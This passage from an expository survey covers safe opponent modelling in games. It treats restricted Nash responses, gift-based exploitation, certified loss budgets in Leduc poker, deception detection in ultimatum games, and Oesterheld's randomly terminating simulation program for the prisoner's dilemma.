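The agent models the opponent as saying "a" with a 1 or 2, saying "b" with a 4 or 5, and tossing a coin to choose between them with a 3. If this is right, the agent always wins by betting on 1 to 3 after "a" and on 3 to 5 after "b". If the opponent reverses its signals, the same bets win only when the card is a 3, which happens one time in five. Choosing bets by coin toss guarantees a one-half chance of winning. If the model is wrong with probability q, trusting it wins with probability at least 1 − 0.8q, which is no worse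 than a half as long as q is at most 5/8. The agent can therefore do better by acting on a model that is more likely to be wrong than right, because its chance of winning rises by 0.5 if the model is right and falls by at most 0.3 if it is wrong.

The trade-off is less favourable in matching pennies. Suppose the agent predicts its opponent's coin and matches the prediction with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ runs from 0 for no trust to 1 for complete trust. Its average payoff is λ if the prediction is right and −λ if it is wrong. The best reply to the opponent's actual move earns 1, so the agent falls short by 1 − λ if the prediction is right and by 1 + λ if it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can reduce one of these shortfalls without increasing the other.

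### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can lose something every round if the model is wrong. In a repeated zero-sum game, an agent can sometimes avoid this by risking only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm published algorithms that do this in 2015. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), an earlier paper had conjectured that an agent could not exploit an opponent without risking the equilibrium payoff.

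The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and a running total of zero. After each round, it calculates its strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual move, subtracts the equilibrium payoff, and adds the result to the total. In the next round, it may play the best response to its model of the opponent among all strategies whose exploitability does not exceed the total.

Suppose the opponent in rock, paper, scissors has a fourth move, forfeiting the round, which always loses 1. If the opponent forfeits once, the balance rises to 1, and the agent can risk playing paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent then plays scissors, the balance returns to zero and the agent goes back to the equilibrium mix. The agent has averaged 0 over the two rounds, as equilibrium play guarantees. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2.

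The account has to record average winnings, because actual winnings include luck. Suppose the agent plays the equilibrium mix in the first round and, if it wins, risks the point it gained by playing paper in the second round, where the opponent plays scissors. The agent wins the first round a third of the time, so it loses a third of a point on average in the second. The first round is worth nothing on average, so the agent expects to finish with less than it could have guaranteed.

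Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that this kind of exploitation is possible only if the opponent can make a "gift", a choice that lowers its expected payoff even against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, because every move averages 0 against the equilibrium mix. Even if the opponent plays rock half the time, the agent can't profit from it without first taking a risk. Poker has many gifts, such as folding a hand that cannot lose.

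### Checking a strategy before playing it

An agent rarely starts with a reliable model of its opponent. Ganzfried's *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) suggests playing an equilibrium strategy for a number of rounds and then testing whether the opponent's play differs clearly from equilibrium. If the test finds no clear difference, the agent keeps playing the equilibrium strategy, since a strong or deceptive opponent could exploit any attempt to do better.

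In July 2026, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combined such tests with restricted responses and added a check on the finished strategy. They call the method confidence-scheduled restricted responses. Their main test was Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards. Each player holds one card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. In a match of 800 hands, the agent proceeds as follows:

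1. It begins with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent folds, calls or raises in each of 12 kinds of situation.
2. At six points in the match, it compares these frequencies with equilibrium play. It accepts a deviation only if the whole margin of error lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of even one false alarm in the match is at most 5 per cent.
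3. It builds a model from the smallest deviations that fit the evidence, then computes restricted responses to that model for different values of p.
4. Before playing a response, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it. This figure is the loss certificate. The agent plays the response only if the certificate is within a fixed budget, here 0.15 chips a hand, and otherwise tries a lower p.

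The certificate does not depend on the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the agent's gain but cannot raise the expected loss above the budget, even against an opponent that knows the agent's strategy. The actual loss can still exceed the budget if the agent has bad luck with the cards.

Li and Huang ran the method against 24 programmed opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many places. The table gives the average gain, in chips per hand, over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

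| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the estimated model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with certificate | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The agent with the certificate gained less than a fifth of what it could have with perfect knowledge. It gained slightly less than the simple mixture, which used the same model but was more than 13 times as exploitable. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 did nearly as well and also stayed within the budget, though the method did not guarantee this. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing p at 0.7 produced a strategy 65 per cent over the budget. The certificate added little to the gain in these tests, but it is valuable because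 the agent's maximum expected loss is known before it plays.

The budget mattered most against opponents that adapted. Against one that calculated a perfect reply each time the agent changed its strategy, the agent lost about 0.014 chips a hand, compared with 1.79 for the same program without a budget. Another opponent played badly on purpose, then exploited the agent's attempts to take advantage. Against it, the agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without. Across three games and 36,000 hands of such tests, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the calculation's small error.

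A cautious agent is slow to exploit small deviations, because they take many observations to confirm. If an opponent raises 28 per cent of the time in some situation instead of 10 per cent, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to be sure, and 800 hands supply only a few dozen. Of the 12 opponents with many slight deviations, the agent acted against 1 in matches of 800 hands, 5 in matches of 2,400 and 7 in matches of 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing in 800 hands from three opponents, because their mistakes occurred in a situation that seldom came up. A best response would have beaten each of them by at least 1.3 chips a hand.

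### Exploiting opponents without a certificate

A neural network can learn when to depart from equilibrium without calculating a certificate. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to play Leduc. The network first learned to predict a range of opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learned to move towards the best response, going further against more exploitable opponents.

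Caen and colleagues tested it on 12 new opponents. On average, it gained 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes in poker) a hand over equilibrium play. Most of this came from one opponent that raised wildly, against which it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04. It did 0.171 a hand worse than equilibrium play against an opponent that called slightly too often, apparently because it bluffed against a player who rarely folded.

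Against an equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play would have done. Caen and colleagues describe this as near-equilibrium safety, but an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone, and an opponent that had studied the network could win more. The StratFormer results don't include the worst case, the loss to a perfect opponent, which Li and Huang budget for.

A program can calculate that loss exactly in Leduc, in about three thousandths of a second, but not in games too large to search completely. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* therefore proposes a weaker standard for large games. A program's ordinary strategy is already somewhat exploitable in these games, so the standard requires only that adapting to an opponent does not make the program more exploitable.

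A program that searches only a few moves ahead may also miss its opponent's mistakes. Milec and colleagues give an example from a game of Battleships with four squares and one ship that fills a single square. The opponent always fires at the top left corner last, so hiding the ship there wins every time. An older program that looked one or two moves ahead missed this habit because it assumed perfect play after that point, and it scored 0.25, the equilibrium payoff. Milec and colleagues' program also uses the opponent model beyond the end of its search, and it scored 1. In Leduc, however, they gave the program only two simple strategies to represent its own later play, which were too few for it to recover an unexploitable strategy even when it gave the model no weight.

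### Noticing that no model fits

All these methods protect an agent whose model is wrong. An opponent that reasons more deeply than the agent can behave so that a wrong model looks right, which is harder to guard against. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study agents that cannot represent an opponent with a higher order of theory of mind than they expect. Their method, ℵ-IPOMDP (the first character is the Hebrew letter aleph), lets such an agent notice that something is wrong without working out what.

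One of the two test games is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The order-zero receiver believes the sender is one of two kinds. A self-interested sender starts with a very low offer and raises it after each refusal, up to a limit, so the receiver should hold out for more. A random sender makes every possible offer with equal probability, regardless of refusals, so the receiver should accept everything.

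A sender of order one can exploit this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, senders kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected them to.

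With ℵ-IPOMDP, the receiver makes two checks each round for every kind of sender it believes possible:

- It simulates many sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. If the real offers shrink much more than the simulated ones, they are too repetitive.
- It simulates how much money it should have received by now and compares this with its actual total.

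If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no kinds are left, the receiver refuses every further offer. This also ends the sender's income, so the receiver is giving up money to make greed unprofitable, as an agent does when it turns down some demands for $9. This deters the sender only because the sender can predict the receiver and knows what will trigger the refusals.

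The senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more to keep up the pretence. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The receiver did not always earn more when the gap narrowed, and some settings cut its earnings by more than half. Under most settings, a sender unwilling to give away more than half the money stopped pretending, because a convincing pretence would have cost it too much.

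Strict settings also lead the receiver to punish senders that really are random. The receiver earns an average of 0.5 a round by accepting everything from such a sender, so it loses about 4 units if a false alarm occurs with eight rounds to go. No setting was best against every sender. Even an opponent that is more generous than expected can set off the alarm.

The second game is zero-sum. The row player knows which of two equally likely payoff tables applies, but the column player does not. The tables show the row player's payoffs, and neither player sees any results until the end.

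| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Middle | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Middle | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player that does not model its opponent chooses Top in game 1 and Bottom in game 2. A column player of order zero infers the game from this choice and holds the row player to 0 by choosing Middle in game 1 or Left in game 2. A row player of order one can mislead this column player. In game 1, it opens with Bottom, so the column player concludes that they are in game 2 and chooses Left, which gives the row player 4. But a column player of order two recognises the deception and answers Bottom with Right, which gives the column player 2 a round. The row player cannot represent such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected moves to chance.

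With ℵ-IPOMDP, the row player notices that no order-zero opponent would play like this and switches to the row with the best worst case, which is Top in game 1. The column player's best reply is Middle, and both get 0. The row player knows which game it is playing, and 0 is the most it can guarantee itself in that game. So unlike a refusal to accept any more offers, this fallback gives up no guaranteed payoff.

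### Simulation that stops at random

An agent that can run its opponent's program has less need to infer the opponent's type from past behaviour. But if two programs each simulate the other before choosing, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent's program would do against it and does the same.

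Suppose ε is 5 per cent and the program meets a copy of itself. Each program in the chain of simulations has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain is 20 programs long on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of being longer than 100. The last program cooperates, and every program before it copies that choice. Both players therefore cooperate and get 3 each under the payoffs used earlier.

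Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95 per cent of the time and averages 0.95, whereas always defecting would have guaranteed it 1. With these payoffs, no opponent can push its average below 1 − ε. The defector averages 1.2, far less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. As long as ε is below one third, always cooperating earns at least as much against Oesterheld's program as any other strategy.

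The program avoids becoming a follower because it does not play the best response to its prediction. When it predicts cooperation, it cooperates, even though defecting would get it 5. It is also more robust than Tennenholtz's program, which compares texts. Its weakness is that it must run the opponent's actual program to the end, so a false copy would make its prediction wrong and a program that never finishes would stall it.

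### Games with partly shared interests

Oesterheld's program is unusual in limiting losses in a game that is not zero-sum. Most of the other guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy secures at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, so the agent can measure its losses from that payoff. This doesn't hold in Chicken. Anna averages 2 at the mixed equilibrium, where she swerves half the time, but that strategy guarantees her only 0.5 because Ben might always drive straight.

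If Anna instead measured her losses from her security level of 1, she would count no loss when she swerves for Ben's locked wheel, even though she might have averaged 2 if Ben had known that she couldn't see. She would be counting losses from wrong predictions, but not losses that arise because Ben knows she predicts him.

Some methods extend to general-sum games. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let an agent specify how confident it is in a prediction and how large a safety margin it will accept, then choose a response that balances the two. However, a narrow margin can hurt the agent if its opponent knows its strategy.

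Suppose Anna is willing to fall at most 0.2 below her security level, so she drives straight 20 per cent of the time and otherwise swerves. Ben averages 3.2 by driving straight and 2.6 by swerving, so he drives straight and she averages 0.8. If she drove straight 60 per cent of the time, Ben would average 1.6 by driving straight and 1.8 by swerving, so he would swerve and she would average 3.6. But she would then risk falling 0.6 below her security level. The limit of 0.2 caps the damage from a bad prediction, but it also rules out the commitment that would make Ben swerve.

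Guarding against the worst case can also rule out cooperation. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent that insists on its security level of 1 can never cooperate, because the other player might defect. For games with shared interests or several players, *Safe Equilibrium* instead assumes that each opponent follows the agent's model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response, rather than whatever hurts the agent most. This is more realistic when the others pursue their own interests, but the agent's protection then depends on knowing those interests.

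A guarantee against strategic harm would have to compare the agent's payoff with the payoff it would have got if others had believed it could not predict them. That second payoff is not well defined in games with several equilibria, such as Chicken. It is well defined in two-player zero-sum games, because every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, but publicly known ignorance brings no advantage in those games.
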